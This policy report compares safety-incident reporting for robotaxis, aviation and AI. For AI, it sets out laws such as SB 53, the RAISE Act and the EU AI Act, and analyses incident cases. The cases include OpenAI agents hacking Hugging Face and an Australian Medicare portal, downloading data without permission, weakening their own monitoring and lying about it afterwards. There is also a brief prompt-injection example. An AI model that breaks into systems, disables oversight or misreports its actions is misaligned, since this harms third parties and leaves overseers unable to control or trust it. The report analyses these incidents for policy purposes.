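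In a June 16, 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. They criticized the crash count because Tesla attributes a crash to the system only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds, and because a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. The senators want NHTSA to require every company to report mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, along with the method behind any safety claim it makes publicly. They also want companies to report dangerous events that don't involve a crash, such as blocking emergency vehicles. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter.

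### Does a voluntary rate need a mandatory crash count?

The contrast between Waymo and Tesla suggests that a voluntarily published crash rate is credible only if outsiders can check the crash count against mandatory reports. Teoh and colleagues didn't have to trust Waymo to choose which crashes to count, and Waymo would risk a federal penalty by leaving any out. They did have to trust Waymo's mileage figures, but Waymo would have had to report three times its true mileage to hide a crash rate no better than that of human drivers.

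Insurance claims are another independent count, since the people who file them want money and have no reason to protect the company. But they are harder for outsiders to obtain, and Waymo collaborated on the insurance study of its vehicles.

A mandatory crash count isn't enough either. Cruise, which had to report its crashes, announced that it had 65 percent fewer collisions in its first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) calculated the rates independently, using mileage that California requires companies to report. They found that Cruise crashed more often per mile than Uber's human drivers in the same city, and that Waymo crashed less often, but they cautioned that the samples were too small to settle whether either was safer than people. Much of the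 disagreement over Cruise was about how often human drivers crash. Cruise used a rate of one crash every 15,414 miles, and Chen and Shladover suspected that the study behind it had counted some crashes twice.

Tesla also has to report serious Level 2 crashes, but outsiders would find it hard to use those reports to check its count of 830 major collisions. The redacted software versions make it hard to tell Full Self-Driving from Autopilot, and NHTSA's 30-second window captures crashes that Tesla's does not. Removing the redactions would make the count easier to check, but it would not fix Tesla's comparison with older cars and milder crashes. Researchers found those faults by reading Tesla's description of its method, not by using crash reports.

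Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage, so IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can know how common their crashes are. By Grossman and Milgrom's argument, these companies' silence should look bad now that a rival has published a favourable rate that outsiders can largely check. That suspicion is reasonable for a large fleet, but a small company may, like company C with its three crashes, have too little data for its rate to be informative.

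## Arrangements between voluntary and mandatory reporting

So far, NHTSA has learned far more about failures from mandatory crash reports than from voluntary self-assessments. The best reason to doubt that reporting must always be mandatory is American aviation, which has had a voluntary reporting scheme since 1976. People now send the scheme more than 100,000 reports a year, some of them about their own mistakes.

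### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into Mount Weather on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. Those pilots told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines (NASA, 2021).

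In April 1976, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else to report something that went wrong or a hazard that hasn't yet caused trouble.

The FAA provides funding, but NASA runs the system and pays for its director. NASA (2016) says this arrangement assures independence and confidentiality. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the FAA had recognized that people would not trust a scheme run by the agency that punishes them. NASA sends each reporter a stamped strip as proof of filing. It removes the names of people and companies, and any other identifying details, before sharing a report with the FAA or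 anyone else. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The protection from penalties is limited. If a pilot strays from an assigned altitude by mistake and files a report within ten days, the FAA can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. However, it can't use the report to do so, and it waives the penalty, such as a suspended licence. *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a note by the law firm Shackelford, explains that the waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The ten days now run from when the pilot knew, or should have known, of the problem. AOPA notes that before the FAA formalized this, a pilot who first heard of a problem from an inspector several weeks after the flight could miss the deadline.

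By April 2012 the system had received over a million reports and issued more than 5,550 alerts, according to NASA (2013), or roughly one alert for every 180 reports. The alerts go to people who can correct the problem, but these totals don't show how many hazards anyone removed. They are much better evidence that people will file confidential reports than that those reports prevent accidents.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from the reports, even knowing the number of flights, because the share of mistakes that pilots report is unknown. The first million reports took 36 years and the second million about 12, but flying did not become three times as dangerous. If 300 pilots report misreading a taxiway sign one year and 600 the next, the sign may have become more confusing, or a pilots' union may have reminded its members to file reports. The waiver probably also affects which errors pilots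 report, since they have more reason to report an error that a controller is likely to have noticed.

NASA describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a complement to mandatory reporting. Accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, and the ASRS collects their precursors, the near misses that NHTSA's crash files leave out.

### Do penalties and publicity make people less candid?

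The case for confidentiality is partly that some information is known to only one person. If a pilot mishears an altitude and corrects the mistake in time, an inspector may have nothing to find. A law could require the pilot to report the mistake, but the regulator would seldom be able to tell when someone had disobeyed. Because an honest report would expose the pilot to punishment, people who obeyed the law would be worse off than those who ignored it, and publishing names would increase that disadvantage.

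Aviation's experience fits the argument. AOPA recalls that pilots were sceptical of the ASRS at first, but they now file in large numbers. However, confidentiality, the waiver and an independent recipient were all introduced together, so the totals can't show which of them mattered, or how many reports a compulsory scheme would have collected. A pilot who files a report may also keep a licence, whereas a company that published a self-assessment received only praise from the Department of Transportation. The ASRS is therefore evidence only for voluntary reporting that carries a reward.

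Mandatory reporting doesn't guarantee full disclosure either, as the Cruise case shows. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, says that the state took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise later signed a consent order with NHTSA over its reporting under the crash-reporting order.

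A confidential reporting scheme would have been the wrong remedy, even though fear of the consequences may well have made Cruise less forthcoming. The ASRS waiver excludes accidents, and the public had a strong interest in knowing what the car had done. Because reporting was compulsory, the agencies could also act against Cruise once they discovered that its account was misleading.

The argument applies only partly to automated vehicles. A robotaxi's sensors and computers record much of what a pilot would have had to remember, so the regulator's difficulty is getting the company to share its records. Removing the company's name from a report would also hide little, because the industry is small. According to the Assembly's paper, only one or two companies currently hold a California permit to run a commercial driverless service, so a report about a stalled driverless taxi in San Francisco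 would practically identify its owner.

A test driver who nodded off, a remote operator watching too many cars, or an engineer who thinks a release went out too early knows things that no sensor records. These people resemble pilots much more than their employers do, and a confidential channel run by somebody other than NHTSA might well collect information from them that the crash reporting order never will. Whoever runs the channel would have to remove identifying details as well as names, because an employer can often guess which engineer worked on which release.

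### California: data in return for a permit

Under conditional disclosure, a company may stay out of a scheme, but it must report once it accepts a benefit. California has done this with automated vehicles since 2014. A company that wants to test on the state's roads needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which comes with reporting duties. Thirty-six companies now hold a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. Permit holders' vehicles covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver.

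Until 2026, the best-known duty was to report disengagements each year, meaning occasions when the automated mode switches off or a test driver takes over. Journalists and companies could divide the miles driven by the number of disengagements and rank the results. The California DMV warned against this, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* says the reports are not designed for comparisons.

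Suppose two companies test identical software for 100,000 miles each. Each fleet meets 100 doubtful situations, ten of which would end in a crash if the driver didn't take over. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, so they take over 100 times and avoid all ten crashes. The second tells its drivers to let the software try to handle the situation first. They take over 25 times, once too late to prevent a crash. The first company reports a disengagement every 1,000 miles and the second every 4,000, so the second looks four times better even though it had a crash and the first did not.

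Companies also tested on different roads and probably interpreted the reporting duty differently, since the state's own documents describe it differently. The definition in the Assembly's paper covers failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the old duty as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

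The reports also left out a lot of driving. Lin and colleagues note that the reports did not cover simulation, private roads or some testing outside California. They also did not cover vehicles running under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and as more of its driving became commercial, less of it fell under the disengagement rule.

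NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) raised the more serious objection that relying too heavily on these counts could discourage test drivers from intervening when they should. Publicity would then affect road safety as well as the honesty of the reports. NHTSA still considered the data useful for tracking one system over time, for example to find intersections it handles poorly. The objections to ranking don't apply to that use, provided the company doesn't change its instructions to drivers.

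California dropped disengagement reports in the rules it adopted on April 28, 2026:

| Subject | 2018 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Test driver takes over | Disengagements, reported yearly | Only takeovers in response to a system failure, reported monthly |
| Driverless car stuck in a traffic lane | No report | Place, duration and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, among other details |
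| Hard braking | No report | Events above a set threshold, for test vehicles |
| Miles driven | Yearly, for test vehicles | Monthly for test vehicles, and also required for commercial service |
| Crashes | Test vehicles only | All permit holders, in NHTSA's format |

The reports of stuck cars fill a gap, because the DMV had learned of such cases only from news stories and social media, even though they had become common. In December 2025, for instance, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals and left Waymo cars stopped in the road. Companies must now also report whether several of their cars stopped at once.

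The braking rule defines one kind of near miss by physical measurements. A company must report when a test vehicle brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour). The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The DMV narrowed it to avoid collecting reports of harmless manoeuvres that could mislead the public, but this also leaves out slower streets, where a child is more likely to run into the road.

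The new definition of a system failure, which covers a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably, still leaves room for judgement. If every component works but the software misjudges a cyclist, a company might decide that nothing failed. The DMV adopted this measure after companies told it that disengagements had little to do with safety. The companies were largely right, but the new reporting duty may also be easier for them to interpret in their favour.

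Unlike NHTSA, California now requires companies to report their mileage and to confirm when they have had no system failures in a month. NHTSA stopped requiring such confirmations in 2025. If NHTSA rescinds its crash reporting order, California will still require crash reports on the June 2025 terms. Companies had 120 days, until about late August, to prepare for most of the new requirements, so it is too early to judge the results.

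A permit also gives the state leverage over companies that report badly. Until 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did either because both are so drastic. When Cruise cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV instead negotiated with Cruise, which voluntarily halved its fleet. Now the DMV can order a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a smaller area, and it can act against a company that ignores a request for information.

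### AV STEP: a benefit that wasn't worth the price

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a federal version of conditional disclosure called the AV STEP programme. Companies could have joined voluntarily and applied through the programme for exemptions from federal vehicle standards, for example to build a car without a steering wheel. In return, participants would have had to report much of what the crash reporting order does not cover.

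Each quarter, a participant would have reported its number of vehicles and its automated miles, broken down by postal code, hour of the day and whether a trained person was on board to take over. It would also have reported sharp braking, unplanned interruptions, vehicles that staff had to recover from the road, and contacts too minor to count as crashes. NHTSA also asked how the participating fleet compared with the company's other operations, so that a company could not enrol only its best service and let the public assume the rest performed as well.

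Companies would have had to file separate reports on some events, including crashes in which the automation was off (with video of the most serious ones) and traffic violations they knew about, whether or not the police had issued a ticket.

Applicants would also have needed an independent assessment of their safety case. NHTSA would have barred assessors whose fee depended on the result. It also wanted applicants to disclose any other assessments they had started, in case they had dropped an unfavourable one and hired another assessor. Acceptance would have certified only that the company had shown sound engineering processes and adequate resources, not that its vehicles were safe.

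NHTSA withdrew the proposal in late June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the agency's main reason, which was that industry comments indicated participation would be "minimal". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had warned that for most applicants the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit. The National Safety Council also objected, arguing that the programme should be mandatory. Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessors and how the programme would fit with state rules.

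The Alliance's assessment was probably correct, and NHTSA's other policies strengthened it. A company whose vehicles meet the existing standards needs no approval from NHTSA, so AV STEP offered it little beyond a better reputation. Companies that did need an exemption had other routes, which NHTSA made easier in 2025. The agency is now rewriting the standards, and NHTSA's *Cutting Red Tape* says that individual exemptions may then be unnecessary. A company will not share data in return for something it can get without sharing it. California can require more data because companies cannot test on its public roads without its permission.

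AV STEP would also have produced an unrepresentative sample even if some companies had joined, because those with poor records had the most reason to stay out. NHTSA's planned mandatory rule, by contrast, is still on the federal agenda, according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable.

### Matching the arrangement to the information

Severe incidents are important enough that reporting them should be mandatory. They also leave records with hospitals, police and insurers, so a regulator has some chance of catching a company that hides one. Confidentiality is less useful here, because the regulator doesn't depend entirely on the company's willingness to report.

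Near misses need two reporting arrangements. When a vehicle's computers can detect the event, such as hard braking or a car stuck on a railway crossing, a regulator can set a threshold for reporting and require companies to report these events and their mileage as a condition of a permit. Such a rule would miss a case where a remote operator sent a car the wrong way and noticed in time. The operator may be the only person who can explain that mistake, and a regulator is most likely to hear about it through a confidential scheme that waives penalties. Those reports would help identify hazards but could not be used to rank companies.

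Officials can best collect evidence about design before they give a company something it wants, while they can still ask questions and refuse. California now requires applicants to describe their safety case and, for cars, to complete 50,000 test miles at each stage. That distance is too short to show much about crashes. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would average about 0.2 injury crashes over 50,000 miles, so even a system several times more dangerous could easily finish without one. The DMV must therefore rely mostly on the safety case. It asks companies only to explain how their evidence supports the case, because the evidence itself may be "highly technical and voluminous". What the DMV learns will depend on how hard its reviewers question that explanation.

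## Reporting AI incidents

Under NHTSA's crash reporting order, a company can usually tell whether it has something to report. A crash involves physical contact at a particular time and place, and the company involved is named on NHTSA's service list. Outsiders can look for the crash in police records or local news. Many harms from AI systems lack at least one of these features.

AI systems can cause harm without physical contact, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself) copies private files. Harm can also build up gradually rather than in a single event. In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that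 several changes had combined badly. Any bad decisions the flattery led to would have been spread across many separate conversations, and few of those users would have thought to blame an update.

Deciding which company should report can also be hard. Someone may use one company's model through another company's app, which runs on a third company's servers. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single company sees all the signs of harm. They also ask whether a fault that recurs in many deployments of a model counts as one incident or many, a question that seldom arises with car crashes.

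Some AI incidents resemble vehicle crashes. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, for example, the incident has an identifiable date, victim and developer. Lawmakers mostly based reporting duties on the severity of the harm, though they could have based them on events of this kind.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

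- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
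- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, but its duties do not start until January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the final version in March 2026. In late October, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still listed the January start date. Illinois has also passed a law with this definition.

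The EU AI Act (2024) defines a "serious incident" more broadly in some ways, since an incident that leads to one death qualifies even without any loss of control. The definition covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.

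Two European duties use this definition. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main ones to December 2027 or later.

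The other duty covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for these reports. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still report serious incidents under the Act.

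| | California | New York (from January 2027) | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating in the state | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What qualifies | Critical safety incidents | The same | Serious incidents; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
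| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised totals each year from January 2027 | Anonymised totals each year from January 2028, sent to lawmakers | No routine publication |
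| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state reporting requirements are much lighter than NHTSA's. A report to California or New York needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, while NHTSA's public crash file had 137 columns in 2024. A company must also update NHTSA when it learns something important about a serious crash. But an AI developer that learns more about an incident "may file an amended report" under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and California's wording is the same.

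New York's rule for when the reporting period begins is closer to NHTSA's. The period can begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay its report by putting off a formal conclusion. California's period begins when the developer discovers the incident, and the law does not specify how sure the developer must be.

The state penalties apply only to large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A company that hid a single crash from NHTSA could owe more than $1 million after 36 days. But the New York office can write further rules, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) mentions information gathered after an incident as one thing the office might require. New York's reports could therefore become more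 useful than they would be with the four fields alone.

Congress may replace the state duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care, and let the federal government block unsafe models. The state laws stand unless Congress passes something like these drafts. California and New York have also planned for a federal scheme that does not replace their laws. Their offices would accept reports made under it if it is at least as strict, though New York would still require a copy of each report.

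### Four cases

The table applies these definitions to three incidents that OpenAI's agents caused in 2026 and to the death of a ChatGPT user in 2025, as if every law had been in force at the time.

| Case | How it came out | California and New York | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models on July 21 | Uncertain | Probably reportable, though one of the models was unreleased |
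| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | The Australian government learned of it in September | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI disclosed it on October 20, 2026 | Uncertain | Probably not reportable |
| Death of a ChatGPT user, April 2025 | His parents sued in August 2025 | Not reportable | Uncertain, for a similar death in the EU |

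Hugging Face, which runs the leading online repository of AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI system attacked it on July 11, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI later said that its models had done this during an internal test of their hacking ability. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted on July 24 that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. On July 28, Reuters reported, citing an executive, that the agent had also compromised a customer of another company, Modal Labs.

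Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the state definition covers the break-in. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the category for deception could apply. The models got around restrictions, but whether they deceived OpenAI depends on what they concealed. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, since OpenAI was testing for hacking, not for attacks on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet.

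That requirement may be easier to meet than they suggest. The law's list of catastrophic risks includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. A regulator would still have to connect the incident to a risk of mass injury or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI could reasonably dispute that connection.

The European code has a simpler test, because it sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is hurt. The remaining doubt is whether the Act applies to one of the two models. The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and OpenAI was still testing this one and had not released it.

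Whether OpenAI reported on time would also have depended on which rules applied. If it learned of its models' role on July 16, when Hugging Face published its statement, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 19, the code's five-day deadline on July 21 and California's 15-day deadline on July 31. OpenAI's public announcement on July 21 would have met California's deadline but missed New York's, though a confidential report could have come earlier.

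In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The state definition probably doesn't cover the incident, because its category for deception concerns a model that subverts its own developer's controls, and an agent can get past someone else's controls without deceiving its developer. In Europe, it is doubtful that this counts as a serious breach, because the effects were small, and the Act's category for fundamental rights concerns duties under EU law.

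Even if the incident had been reportable in California, the report would have gone to state officials. SB 53 lets them pass reports to the legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or the victim. Unlike people in a car crash, who normally know about it, the owner of a breached website may not know about the breach. For incidents like this one, a duty to tell the victim promptly would probably do more good than a duty to tell a regulator.

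According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation.

This is closer to the state definition than either of the other OpenAI cases because it concerns the developer's own monitoring. But the law covers a model that uses deception to subvert monitoring. An agent that sincerely believed it had permission did not deceive anyone, so the law probably doesn't cover the case in which the agent denied nothing. In the other case, the agent lied afterwards, and lawyers could dispute whether a lie that hides subversion is part of the subversion. The developer must also decide whether the event shows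 a materially increased catastrophic risk. Any report OpenAI filed would be confidential, so the public could not tell whether it had filed one.

The European definition is narrower here. It requires harm, and weakened monitoring is closer to a near miss.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that the chatbot contributed to his death, which OpenAI denies responsibility for. The state definition does not cover such a death unless it resulted from a theft of weights or a loss of control, and a chatbot conversation is neither in any ordinary sense. Even if the same fault contributed to 60 suicides in 60 homes, the definition might still not cover them, because they might not count as a "single incident" and a chatbot's conversation might not be any of the kinds of conduct that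 the law lists.

In Europe, a single death could be reportable because the Act includes indirect harm. Under the code, the provider would have ten days to report it after suspecting a causal link. The provider could still argue that there was no incident or malfunction because the chatbot answered roughly as designed. NHTSA's approach avoids much of this argument, since the reporting period starts with an allegation that meets the criteria, whether or not the company accepts it.

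### A trigger more like a crash

Three of the four categories in the state definition require actual harm, and the fourth requires judgements about deception and risk that a company may not be able to make at first. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to provide the information needed to make those judgements. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or reveal failures of safety and security.

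This would cover far more, but a company would still have to decide what counted as unexpected. Lawmakers could instead list events that an engineer can recognise without having to infer the model's intentions. For example, a developer might have to report when its agent enters a computer system without the owner's permission, when an agent switches off or alters monitoring, when model weights leave the developer's control, or when someone alleges that an AI system contributed to a death. Developers would then have had to report all four cases above.

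A list like this would also cover trivial events, just as NHTSA receives many reports of robotaxis that other drivers bumped from behind. For example, an AI agent might open a web page that the page's owner had meant to keep private, then close it. To deal with this problem, NHTSA set short deadlines for reporting serious crashes and monthly ones for less serious crashes. Arnold and Llerena likewise suggest periodic reports for events that need no urgent response, and would let companies combine and anonymise some of these reports.

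### OpenAI's published incidents

OpenAI set up a public page of incidents after the Hugging Face break-in, but the page was incomplete. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

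OpenAI announced its procedure for disclosing incidents on September 16, together with six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that any employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve outside parties, take longer, though the company may issue an early notice. Employees who want an incident published but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

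These deadlines seem to start only after OpenAI has found an incident, so they don't limit how long one can go unnoticed. By October 16 the page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose most of them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the last four incidents added all happened in June, and that OpenAI did not know of three of them until August or September. A more recent incident, however, was listed within ten days of happening.

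An entry can include the date, the family of models involved, extracts from the model's written reasoning, OpenAI's rating of the severity, and the changes it made afterwards. The state laws require much less detail than this, and automated vehicle companies' self-assessments are far more flattering. OpenAI admits, for instance, that an automated grader did not consistently flag a model's misconduct, which could prompt other developers to check their own graders. In response to this and other incidents, OpenAI cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic.

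Outsiders can tell from the series that several kinds of misbehaviour occur, that OpenAI's monitoring missed some of them for months, and roughly how the company responded. They can't tell how often a model misbehaves, because OpenAI doesn't give a number of tasks or training runs to compare with the 19 incidents. The count also depends on how OpenAI groups events. One entry covers 27 summaries in which a model had inserted instructions to itself, and another covers uploads to public websites on two occasions.

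This grouping may explain a discrepancy over dates. Forlini dates the earliest incident in the series to January, while Fried and Sabin date one to the previous October. The entry about the uploads covers both months.

Some entries are also hard to match with events that outsiders know about. In one of the June cases, which OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI did not name the website, so readers can't tell from the entry whether it was the Australian portal. The company did not immediately answer when Fortune asked. OpenAI may have had security or legal reasons to withhold the name, but without it outsiders can't compare the company's account with the victim's.

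The series is voluntary reporting without the independent recipient and protection from penalties that aviation's system gives pilots. OpenAI decides what to include, and a developer that publishes its failures gets mostly criticism in return. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Publishing 19 incidents could make OpenAI look worse than a rival that monitors less and publishes nothing.

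Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework. It is fair to credit OpenAI for this, but someone else published first in the two best-known cases, the Hugging Face break-in and the wiki posts. A series that a company controls is most trustworthy when outsiders have another way to find out what it has left out.

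### Databases built from news reports

Several public databases collect AI incidents without relying on developers to report them. Sidhu and colleagues compare how these databases define an incident. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media and defines an incident as an event that caused actual harm. The AIAAIC Repository includes events that could cause harm, but only once they become public. Counts from different databases are therefore not interchangeable.

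The AI Incident Database collects reports on the Hugging Face break-in from the Guardian, Reuters, Wired and others. Together, the reports show how the known extent of the attack grew from one company on the first day to several outside accounts and services a week later. OpenAI had no control over which reports were included, and a family or a journalist can submit a case that a company would rather leave out.

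But journalists can't report what nobody outside the company has noticed. The Medicare breach happened in June, and a database drawing on news reports was unlikely to include it before the Australian government found out in September. The misbehaviour that OpenAI found in its own training runs would probably never have reached the news by itself. The news is a better source for harms like the death of Adam Raine, where a family knows what happened and wants others to know.

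The number of entries in an AI incident database is a poor measure of danger, because it rises when newspapers take more interest in AI or volunteers submit more cases. The AI Incident Database runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions. Researchers have used such databases to find recurring kinds of harm, which does not require a complete count. This work is harder because the AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes and nobody has applied any of them to every entry.

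Reports from ordinary people are useful even to companies with extensive monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. California and New York will accept reports from the public, but their offices only have to review those from developers.

### What an AI report should contain

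News reports rarely contain what an investigator needs to explain why an agent misbehaved. Ezell and colleagues propose collecting activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools that the agent used. They divide possible causes into three groups. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends its user's private data to a stranger:

- A system factor comes from how the developer built the agent. Here, the developer may have failed to filter malicious text.
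- A contextual factor comes from the task or the surroundings, such as the web page itself.
- A cognitive error is a mistake in how the agent understood or decided something. In this case, it treated the page's text as if the user had written it.

Depending on the cause, the developer could improve the filter, block certain websites, or train the agent to give the user's instructions priority. A one-paragraph summary would rarely show which fix was needed.

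The table combines fields from Ezell and colleagues, the reporting frameworks that Sidhu and colleagues compare, and the questions Arnold and Llerena asked about Hugging Face. The last row is based on the lesson of the crash data.

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start, end, detection, and notice to victims, each marked as known or estimated | Shows how long the developer took to notice and to tell others |
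| Model and version | The exact model, its standing instructions and the surrounding software, including for unreleased models | Identifies other users exposed to the same fault |
| Permissions | The accounts, tools and network access the agent had, and any safeguards the developer had switched off | Separates an agent that broke its limits from one that had too few |
| Logs | Instructions, actions, responses from tools, and written reasoning | Lets an investigator reconstruct the sequence |
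| Harm | Who suffered it, how badly, and whether it continues | Helps officials decide what is urgent |
| Cause and repair | The developer's best explanation so far, similar earlier events, and what it has changed | Lets others check for the same weakness |
| Amount of use | Tasks or conversations in the same period, by type of permission, and the share that the developer monitored | Turns a count into a rate |

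The model version in an AI incident report corresponds to the software version in a crash report. If an incident involves a version that a million people use, a regulator may want to act the same day. Permissions roughly correspond to the operational design domain (ODD), because they describe the conditions in which the developer or user let the system operate. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. An investigator would want to know whether the task needed that much access.

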